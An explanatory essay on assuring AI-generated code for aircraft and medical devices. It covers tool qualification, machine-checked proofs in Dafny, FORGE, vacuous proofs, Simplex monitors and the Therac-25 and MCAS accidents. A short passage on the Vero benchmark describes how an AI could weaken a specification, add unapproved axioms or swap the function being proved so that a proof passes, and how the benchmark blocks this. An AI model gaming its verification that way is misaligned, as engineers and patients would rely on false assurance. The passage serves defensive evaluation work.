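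**Repeatable behaviour** also takes mostly money and care to achieve. A model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and its operator can make it always take the likeliest piece. Rounding differences between computers can still change the result when two pieces are almost equally likely, so the maker would have to keep the hardware and surrounding software the same too. Even then, the model would only give the same answer to the same words. Changing "shall" to "must" in a requirement might produce a different program, and nobody could tell beforehand whether it would be worse.

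An AI company could supply only part of the development history that TQL-1 requires. It could record all its training data and every step of the training, and let a regulator inspect the records. But the evidence for TQL-1 has to connect each part of the tool to a requirement, and no engineer wrote the billions of numbers that determine what a language model does. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the standards bodies working on rules for AI in aviation, say that machine-learned designs in general can't be traced directly to what the system is for. Measuring how much of the tool's code the tests run wouldn't help much either, because the program that runs a language model does the same multiplications for nearly every prompt, so a handful of prompts could exercise almost all of its code.

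**A specification of correct output** is the one I don't think anyone can supply for instructions in ordinary language. "Raise the spoilers after landing" fits many different programs, some of them dangerous, and no rule picks out the right one. Engineers could make the instruction precise enough that only one behaviour fits it, but they would then have written something close to a SCADE diagram, which a conventional generator could translate.

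A maker who ignored all this and only tested the model would need a very large test. By the formula from the section on testing, the model would have to write about 30,000 functions without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that it gets fewer than one in 10,000 wrong. People would have to verify each function independently, which at an hour per function is about 17 years of work for one engineer. Even then, a program with 1,000 functions could have nearly a 10% chance of containing a wrong one. The result would apply only to that version of the model, and only to requirements like the ones in the test.

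### The rules in preparation

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the earlier guidance to more kinds of AI and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The paper is 239 pages long, isn't binding, and covers large language models, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an anonymous blog post about its opening chapters.

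A joint European and American standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, is further along. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) gives mid-September as the deadline. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development, and it doesn't seem to have appeared by early October 2026. Slides from a June workshop, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, give the end of 2026 as the planned date.

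ED-324 may not help much with coding tools even after it is published, because EUROCAE describes its subject as AI embedded in aircraft and ground equipment, such as a system that recognizes a runway from a camera image. A coding model stays on the engineer's computer, and the spoiler software it writes contains no AI.

ISO/IEC 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, is the draft most relevant to coding tools. ELISA's slides mention an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. A maker can't safely base plans on it until the final text is out.

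ELISA is a project that works on using the Linux operating system in safety-critical products. At the same workshop, Olivier Charrier of the software company Wind River wrote on a slide, "Until the qualification standard is updated, we need a human in the loop" (Charrier, 2026, *AI-Based Tooling*). This was his own view, not a resolution of the workshop. He argues that AI results are probabilistic and so fit badly with a qualification process built around predictable tools. He also asks whether anyone can estimate how many errors an AI checker would miss.

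This seems right as practical advice for today, but the human has to verify the code. Writing about AI systems in general, EASA warns in its September paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Charrier's sentence would allow an engineer to click "approve" on code he hasn't understood, which breaks EASA's rule.

### Medical devices

The FDA recently finalized guidance on software assurance. *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the guidance covers software that manufacturers use to produce devices or run their quality systems, including AI tools used for those purposes. It doesn't apply to software in a medical device, such as a pump, or to software that is itself a medical device.

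Suppose an AI writes two programs for a pump maker. One runs in the factory and rejects pumps that deliver the wrong amount. The other runs inside the pump and controls its delivery rate. The guidance covers the factory program. If that program failed, bad pumps could reach patients, which is a "high process risk". The maker should therefore test it in proportion to that risk, perhaps with scripted tests. Lighter, less formal testing is enough for a program whose failure wouldn't endanger anyone.

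The guidance doesn't cover the rate controller, even if the same model also wrote code that it does cover. So the guidance doesn't show that the FDA accepts unverified AI-written code in devices, or that the FDA forbids AI-written code there. The maker has to follow the rules for device software and rely on evidence about the code itself.

### Qualifying the checker instead

EASA's rule calls for full and independent verification, but a person doesn't have to do all of it. A maker can leave the language model unqualified and use a qualified tool to check its output. The checker can be far smaller than the model, do one narrow job, and have an exact specification, so it avoids most of the problems above.

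Pothon summarizes DO-330's explanatory note on using one tool to check the output of an unqualified tool. The maker has to consider whether the checker covers every objective that applies to the output, whether it is set up correctly, whether the unqualified tool could interfere with it, and whether a single error could affect both tools. Separate teams, separate development and different technical approaches reduce that last risk, while shared components, such as a common library, increase it.

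A second AI agent would be a poor choice of checker, because AI models often make the same mistakes.

A conventional checker does much better, but only on the objectives it covers. A MISRA checker would still miss the spoiler software's misplaced brackets. To catch that fault, a checker needs a machine-readable requirement for when the spoilers may rise, which someone has to write.

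## Machine-checked proof in place of reading the code

Once engineers have a formal specification, such as a mathematical statement of when the spoilers may rise, they can ask an AI for a program and a proof that it meets the specification on every possible input. Separate software then checks the proof.

Code can be verified this way without anyone reading the program or the proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, whether a person or an AI wrote it. People can spend their time on the specification instead.

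### A proof for a dose limiter

Here is a function that should keep the pump to its limit of 10 millilitres an hour. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method LimitRate(ordered: int) returns (rate: int)
  requires ordered >= 0
  ensures rate <= 10
{
  if ordered > 11 { rate := 10; }
  else { rate := ordered; }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, which must be true before the function runs. Here, the ordered rate must not be negative. The "ensures" line is the postcondition, which must be true afterwards. In this case, the pump's rate must be at most 10. The program itself is between the braces.

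Dafny examines each path through the program. If the order is above 11, the rate is 10, which is within the limit. Otherwise the rate equals the order, so Dafny has to show that every whole number from 0 to 11 is at most 10. That is false for 11, so Dafny rejects the program, even though tests at 5, 10, 12 and 50 would all have passed.

If the programmer changes the 11 to a 10, the second path covers only the numbers from 0 to 10, and Dafny accepts the program without running it on any of those numbers. A solver searches for a value that satisfies the precondition but breaks the postcondition, and the proof is complete when the solver shows that none exists.

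Loops are harder because they may run any number of times. Suppose the pump gives an extra dose whenever the patient presses a button, but must never give more than 40 millilitres in total. The programmer must supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every round, such as "the total so far is at most 40". *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that Dafny then proves that the invariant is true at the start, that each round keeps it true, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends. Finding invariants takes skill, so it is a good job for an AI, and a false invariant leads only to a rejected proof.

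Now replace everything between the braces with `rate := 0;`. Dafny accepts this program too, since 0 is less than 10. The pump would never exceed its maximum, and it would never deliver any drug. A better postcondition says exactly what the rate should be:

```dafny
  ensures rate == (if ordered <= 10 then ordered else 10)
```

This specification rules out the function that always returns zero, but it is almost a copy of the program, so reading it saves no time. Xu, Li and colleagues note in *Local Success Does Not Compose* (2025) that full specifications are often about as long as the code. Proof saves the most reading when a requirement is much simpler than the code that meets it. "Never more than 40 millilitres in 24 hours" takes one line, but a program may need hundreds of lines to enforce that limit through power cuts, bag changes and clock changes.

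### What people still have to trust

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle break a proof into elementary steps and check each one with a small core program. People have to trust that core, but not the AI that found the proof. Dafny is more convenient because it finds much of the proof itself, but its users have to trust a larger verifier and solver. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2026) points out that nobody has proved Dafny's standard verifier or compiler correct, and that people have found soundness bugs in both. A soundness bug in a verifier can make it accept a false claim. The paper also shows that such tools can be built and proved correct.

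The AI must also be unable to change what it has to prove. Otherwise it could weaken the specification or add an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on whole verified programs, takes a fresh copy of the project and inserts only the parts the agent was allowed to write. It also rejects proofs that use unapproved axioms and looks for tricks that make the proof apply to one function while the computer runs another. A pump's maker would need similar precautions.

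### A verified kernel and a verified compiler

People had proved substantial programs correct long before AI could help. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. In 2009, its developers finished a proof that about 8,700 lines of C meet a formal specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that seL4 took more than 20 person-years to develop. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct.

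CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the machine-level program it produces behaves as the source program allows. By 2009 it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines, roughly three quarters of which were proof.

A few years later, researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other C compilers on huge numbers of randomly generated programs. Every compiler crashed on some programs and silently mistranslated others. The researchers reported more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, they found wrong translations in an early stage of compilation that the proof didn't yet cover. They tested a later version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations in the verified part.

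They did find a gap in CompCert's formal model of the processor, which left out a 16-bit limit on a number inside an instruction. The proof was valid, but for some programs CompCert produced an instruction with a number too big to fit. The assembler, a separate tool, rejected the instruction, so the mistake did no harm.

The CompCert tests are good evidence that proof removes the kind of fault it covers, but the amount of work seL4's proof took explains why few makers have used it. At that rate, proving a program of 100,000 lines, the length of the compiler that Carlini's agents wrote in two weeks, would take about 230 person-years.

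### From one problem in 161 to whole programs

In 2025, AI models were still bad at this work. Thakur and colleagues gave them 161 short programming problems in English. For each, a model had to write a formal specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by people, write a program, and prove that the program met the hidden specification. The best methods completed all four steps for only one problem.

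Xu and colleagues tested whether models could verify several functions together. They took 300 working Dafny programs, each made of two to five functions, removed the preconditions and postconditions, and asked 13 models to restore them. This is hard because each function's conditions must guarantee enough to verify the next function. In the main results, 95.67% of the answers were valid Dafny but only 3.69% passed the verifier.

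Those two numbers come from the same multi-function programs, so the difference between them doesn't show how much success drops when functions must be verified together, though other papers often cite it as a 92% drop of that kind. On two earlier sets of single functions, 58% and 68% of answers passed the verifier, though one of those sets asked models to restore different annotations. The drop from single functions to multi-function programs is still very large. In the 2026 conference version of *Local Success Does Not Compose*, which has 400 programs, the best model succeeded on only 2% of the chained programs within eight attempts.

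Newer agents do much better on some tasks. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) contains 849 proof tasks from systems software in Rust, for which people had already written the code and the specifications. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of them at an average cost of about $14 each. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested models on producing verified versions of 77 textbook algorithms. Success rates reached 40.3% in Dafny, but only 24.7% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 7.8% in Lean.

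In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the CLEVER test with three newer agents. Under the original rules, the best agent solved 59 of the 161 problems, up from one. The agents had better tools and more time than the earlier models, so the improvement isn't only due to better models. Most of the remaining failures were caused by errors in the benchmark, where 80 of the human-written specifications were faulty. The best agent wrote a program and proved it correct for 92.3% of the problems whose fixed parts were sound.

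Vero is closer to real software. It contains 43 projects, each with several modules, and 2,705 specifications in total. Agents have to write the code and prove that it meets every specification. The best agent finished 27 projects, and ten projects were too hard for every agent Ye and colleagues tried. Agents sometimes made the proofs easier by writing a simpler program that met the same specifications, which is legitimate and often sensible. On harder projects, their changes to one module broke proofs in another.

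AI can now prove the correctness of many programs that specialists would have needed weeks to verify, but a maker can't yet count on it to find a proof for a particular controller. If the attempt fails, the maker at least knows there is no proof, whereas weak tests can pass without any warning that they are weak.

### FORGE and three robot controllers

Few makers of life-critical software write it in Dafny or Lean. In June 2026, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) described FORGE, a system that lets an AI write ordinary Java and then applies formal verification to it. FORGE works in a loop:

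1. People write numbered requirements for a controller.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the Java in five stages, from the overall structure down to the details. It may use only a restricted set of Java constructs.
3. Conventional software, with no AI in it, converts the Java into a model of the controller's modes and the transitions between them. From the code and this model, it generates input for three verifiers.
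4. Dafny checks that each transition keeps its contract, for example by ending in the right mode. FDR4 searches the model for states where the controller gets stuck or loops internally forever. Isabelle proves that every mode has some operation available and that the stated invariants hold.
5. FORGE turns any failure into an instruction about particular lines of Java, and the AI edits them.

Wei and colleagues tried this on three controllers from published projects and ran two comparisons. In the single-pass runs, the AI had one attempt and no feedback. In the compile-only runs, it saw errors from compiling and converting the Java, but not the verifiers' results.

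| Controller | Requirements | Lines of Java | Verified with full feedback | Verified in a single pass | Verified with compile-only feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRanger, a small ground robot | 23 | 221 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Last Response Engine, which keeps an underwater vehicle safe | 51 | 613 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Chemical Detector, a robot that looks for gas leaks | 81 | 618 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

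With full feedback, all 15 runs passed every check after two or three rounds, and larger controllers didn't need noticeably more rounds. The verifiers also caught different faults. In six of the compile-only runs, only Dafny rejected the final program, and in two, only Isabelle did.

A failed run didn't necessarily mean the program was dangerous. All ten single-pass programs for the Chemical Detector failed to compile. All ten for SRanger used the name "clock", which clashed with a reserved word. Isabelle also flagged an empty final mode in the Chemical Detector that Wei and colleagues consider harmless in the Java program. The compile-only runs are more informative, because those programs compiled and converted properly but still failed verification. They show that the AI needed the verifiers' feedback to pass verification, but not how many of the repairs would have prevented an accident.

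Another limitation is that FORGE generates the Dafny contracts, meaning the preconditions and postconditions, from the Java code. If the AI had misread a requirement and made SRanger turn 5 centimetres from an obstacle instead of 50, the contract would presumably contain the same 5, and the proof would succeed. FORGE links each requirement to the code that implements it, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this catches missing implementations, not incorrect ones.

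Wei and colleagues list other limits too. Nobody has proved that the conversion from Java preserves the program's meaning, and nobody has qualified the tools. All three controllers react to events in a similar way and come from the research community for which FORGE's conversion was designed. The study used one company's AI, and a person still started each run and reviewed the result. FORGE doesn't handle systems that mix software steps with continuous physical motion, or requirements about probabilities. Wei and colleagues describe its output as evidence for an engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined".

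### Valid proofs of almost nothing

FORGE's original templates generated some empty conditions that consisted only of "true", which every program satisfies. With those conditions, the first round would have counted as a success, but the result would have been meaningless. Wei and colleagues strengthened the templates and added an automatic check for empty conditions.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading a verifier's approval can be. It reproduced an earlier method in which an AI writes Dafny code and a tool translates it into Python. On one set of problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would eventually stop. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that used a definition from the separate specification.

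The 1.9% is a harsh measure, because a postcondition can be useful without referring to a separate file. Vempaty and colleagues also say that the earlier method isn't defective, since it was never presented as proving more. The 99.1% verification rate is not a correctness rate.

They found the same problem in an early version of their own system. About 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the test for a link to the specification. In one example, the only postcondition was that the result must be at least zero, and the program returned zero, as the useless dose limiter did. After they required the link, 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of problems, and 14.8% on another, still failed hidden tests. The AI-written specifications probably didn't match what the problems required.

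People make such mistakes too. The CLEVER team spent an average of 25 minutes writing each formal specification and 15 minutes reviewing one another's. Sosso and colleagues still found faults in 80 of 161 specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In some cases, the writer had misinterpreted the problem's description. Fifteen specifications used "and" where the writer meant "if … then". In a pump's specification, "if there is air in the tube, the motor stops" would become "there is air in the tube and the motor stops", which no program can satisfy when the tube is clear.

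A proof attempt exposes a specification that is impossible to meet, because the attempt fails. It is much less likely to expose one that is too weak. The three agents each proved programs correct against 24 to 34 of CLEVER's faulty specifications, and their proof attempts revealed only about half of the faults.

### Timing and hardware

A proof that a program's output is correct doesn't cover how long the output takes. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. After a tool translated them into Python, six passed the competition's own tests, 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. Some of the delay may come from the translation, and competitions set tight time limits. But a verified pump program that takes two seconds to react to air in the tube can be just as dangerous as one that doesn't react.

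Engineers can analyse a program's worst-case running time separately, or include deadlines in some kinds of formal specification. They have to remember to do so, because `LimitRate` would pass the same proof even if it took an hour to run.

The hardware can also break the proof's assumptions. The proof for `LimitRate` shows that the program commands at most 10 millilitres an hour, but a worn or badly calibrated motor might deliver 12. A stray particle can flip a bit in the pump's memory and turn a 2 into a 10. No proof about the program rules out these faults, so the pump still needs physical tests and a way to detect such failures.

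### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The most dangerous assumptions may be about sensors and people. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor's reading of that angle was too high.

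The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots pulled it back up more than 20 times, until the pilots lost control and all 189 people on board died. A false reading also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died.

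As far as investigators could tell, the software did what its requirements said. In simplified form, the main one might read:

> If the measured angle is too steep, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, move the tail to lower the nose.

Even if an AI had written code for this requirement and a checker had accepted a proof that the code met it, both aircraft would still have crashed, because the measured angle was wrong.

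The proof might have helped if the specification had referred to the aircraft's actual angle, for example "never lower the nose unless the aircraft is really flying too steeply". The checker would have rejected the program, because the program receives only the sensor's reading. To get the proof accepted, the engineers would have had to add the assumption that the sensor is always accurate to within a few degrees. A reviewer could then have asked what happens if a bird hits the sensor.

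This wouldn't necessarily have been enough. Boeing had considered that MCAS might act by mistake, but assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. An engineer could write that assumption into a formal specification, but only experiments with real pilots could show whether it was true. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to stay off if they disagree, and to act only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

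### Who should write and read the specification

If an AI writes both the specification and the program, it can make the same mistake in both, just as it can in a program and its tests. It could prove the faulty dose function correct against a specification with the same wrong conversion. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriEquivBench* that the difficulty of judging how good a specification is holds back progress in this field.

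An AI can still write the first draft of the specification, since writing formal logic is slow and CLEVER's faults show that even careful people get it wrong. But someone who understands the device's use has to decide what the specification should say. For the dose limiter, a checker could not discover from the formula that an order for 50 millilitres an hour is probably a typing error. A pharmacist might point this out and say that the pump should refuse the order and alert the nurse instead of delivering 10 without warning.

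Few pharmacists can read Dafny, so most need help from someone who can. That person could translate the formula back into English without seeing the original requirement, and the pharmacist could compare the translation with the requirement. They could also check together that the specification gives the result the pharmacist expects in particular cases, such as orders of 0, 10, 11 and 50.

The reviewers should also test the specification with wrong programs. If it accepts a limiter that always returns zero, it is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues describe an automatic version, which runs the postcondition on known right and wrong outputs and checks that it accepts only the right ones. Someone still has to supply those outputs, and the specification can still accept a wrong output that nobody thought to include.

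AI models can be good reviewers of specifications. Claude found the faults in CLEVER's specifications, and at least one of the other two agents independently objected to 77 of the 81 problems Claude had marked as faulty. But these problems involved short functions and came with example uses. Agreement between models is weaker evidence for a new drug pump, because all of them may lack the same fact about how a ward works.

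### What DO-333 accepts as evidence

Aviation has had rules for using formal proof since 2011, when DO-333 came out as a supplement to DO-178C. DO-333 lets manufacturers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs for the A380.

DO-333 requires a notation with an exact meaning and a sound method, meaning one that never reports that a property holds when it might not. The maker must also state and justify every assumption. An assumption such as "the sensor is always right" would need evidence, and MCAS had none that would have satisfied a careful reviewer.

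If proofs replace tests, measuring which lines the tests ran no longer makes sense. The maker must instead show that the analysis fully covers each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or extra functions. Completeness means the requirements specify an output for every input condition. A limiter whose only requirement is "never exceed 10" should fail the completeness check, because that requirement doesn't specify the rate when a doctor orders 5.

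A proof about source code doesn't cover mistakes the compiler makes, so the maker also has to show that the property still holds in the machine code, or test the machine code as usual. The maker may also need to qualify the proof tools. DO-333 still requires some tests on the real computer, because analysis can't establish that the software and hardware work together.

DO-333 has no special rule for proofs written by an AI, and it doesn't seem to need one, because the evidence comes from the checker. An AI-written specification would be harder to get accepted, because the maker would have to show that it is accurate and complete. Wei and colleagues list requirements validation and independence among the things certification needs beyond their proofs.

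## Confining unchecked code behind a small verified part

A team that can't read a whole program or prove it correct may be able to design the device so that most of the program can't hurt anyone. For example, the maker of a drug pump could put a small verified limiter between a 100,000-line generated program and the motor. The program can request any rate, but the limiter never passes on more than 10 millilitres an hour.

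Engineers already do this with people. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes a pump that lets patients press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify a patient, so the pump has to be safe however often he presses. In some aircraft, a guidance system too complex to certify above level C steers an autopilot certified to level A, and the whole flight control system still has to meet level A. (Level C still requires a good deal of verification.)

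Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a faster one. They run the fast program first and let it rearrange items, but not add, delete or change any. A simple check then goes through the list once to confirm it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct however many errors the fast program contains.

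This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. Few jobs in life-critical software are as easy to check.

### Separating memory and processor time

The limiter is useless if the large program can overwrite its limit or keep it from running. Sha therefore requires proof that faults in the unverified part can't corrupt the verified part, that the verified part always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed.

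If both programs share a processor, a hardware unit can check every memory access against a table of the areas each program may use. When the large program tries to write outside its area, the processor interrupts it and the operating system stops or restarts it. A timer limits processor time. If the large program gets 8 milliseconds out of every 10, the timer interrupts it after 8, even in an endless loop, and the limiter runs.

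Separation can fail if someone sets up the table wrongly, or if another device in the computer writes to memory without going through the check. The large program might also keep the memory so busy that the limiter takes 3 milliseconds to do work that normally takes 2. Separate processors avoid most of these problems, although they may still share a power supply.

Separation also doesn't catch a wrong request sent through the permitted interface. If the large program requests 8 millilitres an hour for a patient who needs 0.5, the limiter will allow it.

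### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a small, separate component that checks a larger one and forces a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. On the pump, it could read a flow sensor in the tube, cut the motor's power if the flow stays above 10 millilitres an hour for half a second, and sound an alarm. These checks don't depend on how the large program chose the rate, so the monitor can be short enough to prove correct.

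*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using this kind of enforcement alongside earlier checks when complete verification isn't feasible. Engineers still need testing and analysis to decide what the monitor should watch and where to set its limits.

The monitor can fail because its sensor reads low, its limit is wrong for the drug, or the switch that cuts the power sticks. It can also break without anyone noticing, because a working monitor usually does nothing visible. Suppose each monitor breaks down once in a million hours on average and the hospital tests it every 1,000 hours. A broken monitor then goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so about one in 2,000 is broken at any moment.

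### Multiplying the failure rates

If the main program fails dangerously λ times an hour, and the monitor misses a fraction m of those failures, the rate at which failures reach patients is:

hazard rate = λ × m

If the main program fails at a rate λ of 10⁻³ per hour and the monitor misses a fraction m of 10⁻⁴ of those failures, the hazard rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in 10 million hours. Testing the whole pump to support that rate would take about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. Testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 hours for the main program and 30,000 simulated failures for the monitor. Ten pumps running at once could complete the 3,000 hours in under two weeks, and the simulated failures would take three and a half days at ten seconds each.

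This saving depends on the monitor missing real failures no more often than simulated ones. The table shows how the result changes if it misses real failures more often, for 10,000 pumps that each run 12 hours a day.

| Situation | Chance that the monitor misses a failure | Hazard rate per hour | Missed failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor independent and always working | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 4 |
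| One monitor in 2,000 is broken | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 26 |
| 1% of failures come from a sensor that both parts use | About 10⁻² | About 10⁻⁵ | 440 |
| A wrong assumption in both parts causes every failure | 1 | 10⁻³ | 44,000 |

In the third row, one in 100 dangerous failures comes from a false reading that the monitor also accepts. Those failures alone add 10⁻⁵ per hour, so even a perfect monitor program would barely improve the result. In the last row, the main program and the monitor might both contain the earlier mistake about drug strength, in which case the monitor would calculate the same wrong dose and approve it.

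A second copy of the main program would therefore make a very poor monitor. According to *GURU* (2026), experience with digital controls in nuclear plants has made shared software faults in identical copies the main concern about common-cause failures. The established defence is to use different designs, though separately written programs can share errors too.

The 10⁻³ figure also needs evidence. If nobody has tested the generated program, it might fail dangerously every time someone switches it on, and the monitor would have to catch all of those failures.

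### The Simplex architecture

Stopping is a poor response if the device is a moving vehicle. The Simplex architecture switches to a backup controller instead. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller that serves as the backup, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. Engineers originally developed the architecture to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems.

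Under Sha's rule, the monitor rejects any command that might put the system in a state from which the backup couldn't recover, and allows the rest. The monitor can't determine whether a steering or braking command is the best one, but the rule doesn't require it to.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second, the car travels another 2 metres between checks, so the backup must take over at 42 metres, plus a margin for measurement errors. If it takes over at 39 metres, the car will hit the obstacle even if the backup brakes perfectly.

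If engineers can guarantee braking of only 4 metres per second squared because the road may be wet, the switch has to happen at 52 metres. A weaker backup leaves the main controller less freedom. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) reduces this problem for mobile robots by letting the system choose among several backups. The robot stayed safe in tests with injected faults. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 in the worst case, which designers have to allow for.

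Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example of the principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with that aircraft. A secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

Simplex fails if the backup can't do what the engineers calculated, for instance because the vehicle is damaged. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a second trigger for such cases, based on how uncertain the system's behaviour has become. Simplex can also fail if its monitor has the wrong position for the vehicle.

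### Physical interlocks and the Therac-25

A physical interlock prevents a dangerous action whatever the software commands. A microwave oven has a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the door. Interlocks can fail when contacts stick or people tape switches down, but a programming error can't change how a switch is wired.

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), shows what can happen when software replaces interlocks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits and regulators' files.

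The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger. The beam struck a target to produce the X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. The strong beam could kill the patient if it came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

Before the Therac-25, AECL built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French company. Both were based on older machines that worked without a computer, and both kept the usual hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored how the electron beam was spread. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and used software checks for many of its jobs instead.

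Eleven Therac-25s went into use, and six known massive overdoses occurred between June 1985 and January 1987. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The program was already setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and a programming error made it check for corrections only at the start of that period. She finished editing within the eight seconds, so the screen and the turntable changed to electrons but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

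The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. The beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it, so they gave a low reading. Such stops were common and had always been harmless, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. The same error killed a second patient in Tyler that spring.

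The software had a check that shut off the beam, but only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds.

A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program checked the turntable's position only if a one-byte number was not zero. During setup, it added one to this number several hundred times. A byte can't hold more than 255, so every 256th addition returned the number to zero. An operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

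The Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed two patients in Tyler on the Therac-25, which lacked the Therac-20's protective circuits. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students started to use it. The students edited treatments in unusual ways and triggered the error, but the circuits prevented the beam from turning on. Comparing the two machines is close to a controlled experiment on the effect of those circuits.

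It also helps explain why the earlier record misled AECL. The older machines' hardware had hidden the danger in some of the software that AECL reused. The Therac-25 then worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, writes that AECL took this as proof of safety. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors because the company believed that testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justification.

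After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, changed the design and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson suggests that the company may have multiplied the switch's failure probability by those of the other interlocks. Multiplying them assumes that the failures are independent, and AECL's calculation also ignored the software. When a hospital in Yakima reported a suspected overdose, AECL used the figure as evidence that the machine couldn't be responsible.

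In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check of the turntable's position, but AECL didn't agree to add one until after the 1987 accident. The final repairs also included a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that the agency couldn't be certain all the dangerous software errors had been found, but was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent another catastrophe.

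In *The Therac-25: 30 Years Later*, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that still exist. Such a backup protects against a software error only if the error can't affect the software that controls the backup.

### What standards demand in return

The safety standards let makers apply less strict requirements to part of a system, but only if they can show that this part can't interfere with the rest.

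DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, calls this kind of confinement partitioning. Programs at different assurance levels can share a computer if no program can change another's code or data, or use more than its own share of processor time. The software that enforces the partitions must meet the level of the most critical program it protects.

DO-178C also allows a lower software level for a program if a monitor can catch its dangerous behaviour. The level can drop to the one assigned to a total loss of the program's function. The monitor has to meet the original level, detect the relevant faults under all necessary conditions, and keep working after the failure it is meant to catch. If losing the function could itself destroy the aircraft, the program stays at level A.

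IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, calls this kind of confinement "segregation". Every part of a class C program is also class C unless the maker gives a reason for a lower class. The maker must identify the segregation that controls the risk and explain how to ensure that it works. The standard gives the example of separate processors that share no resources.

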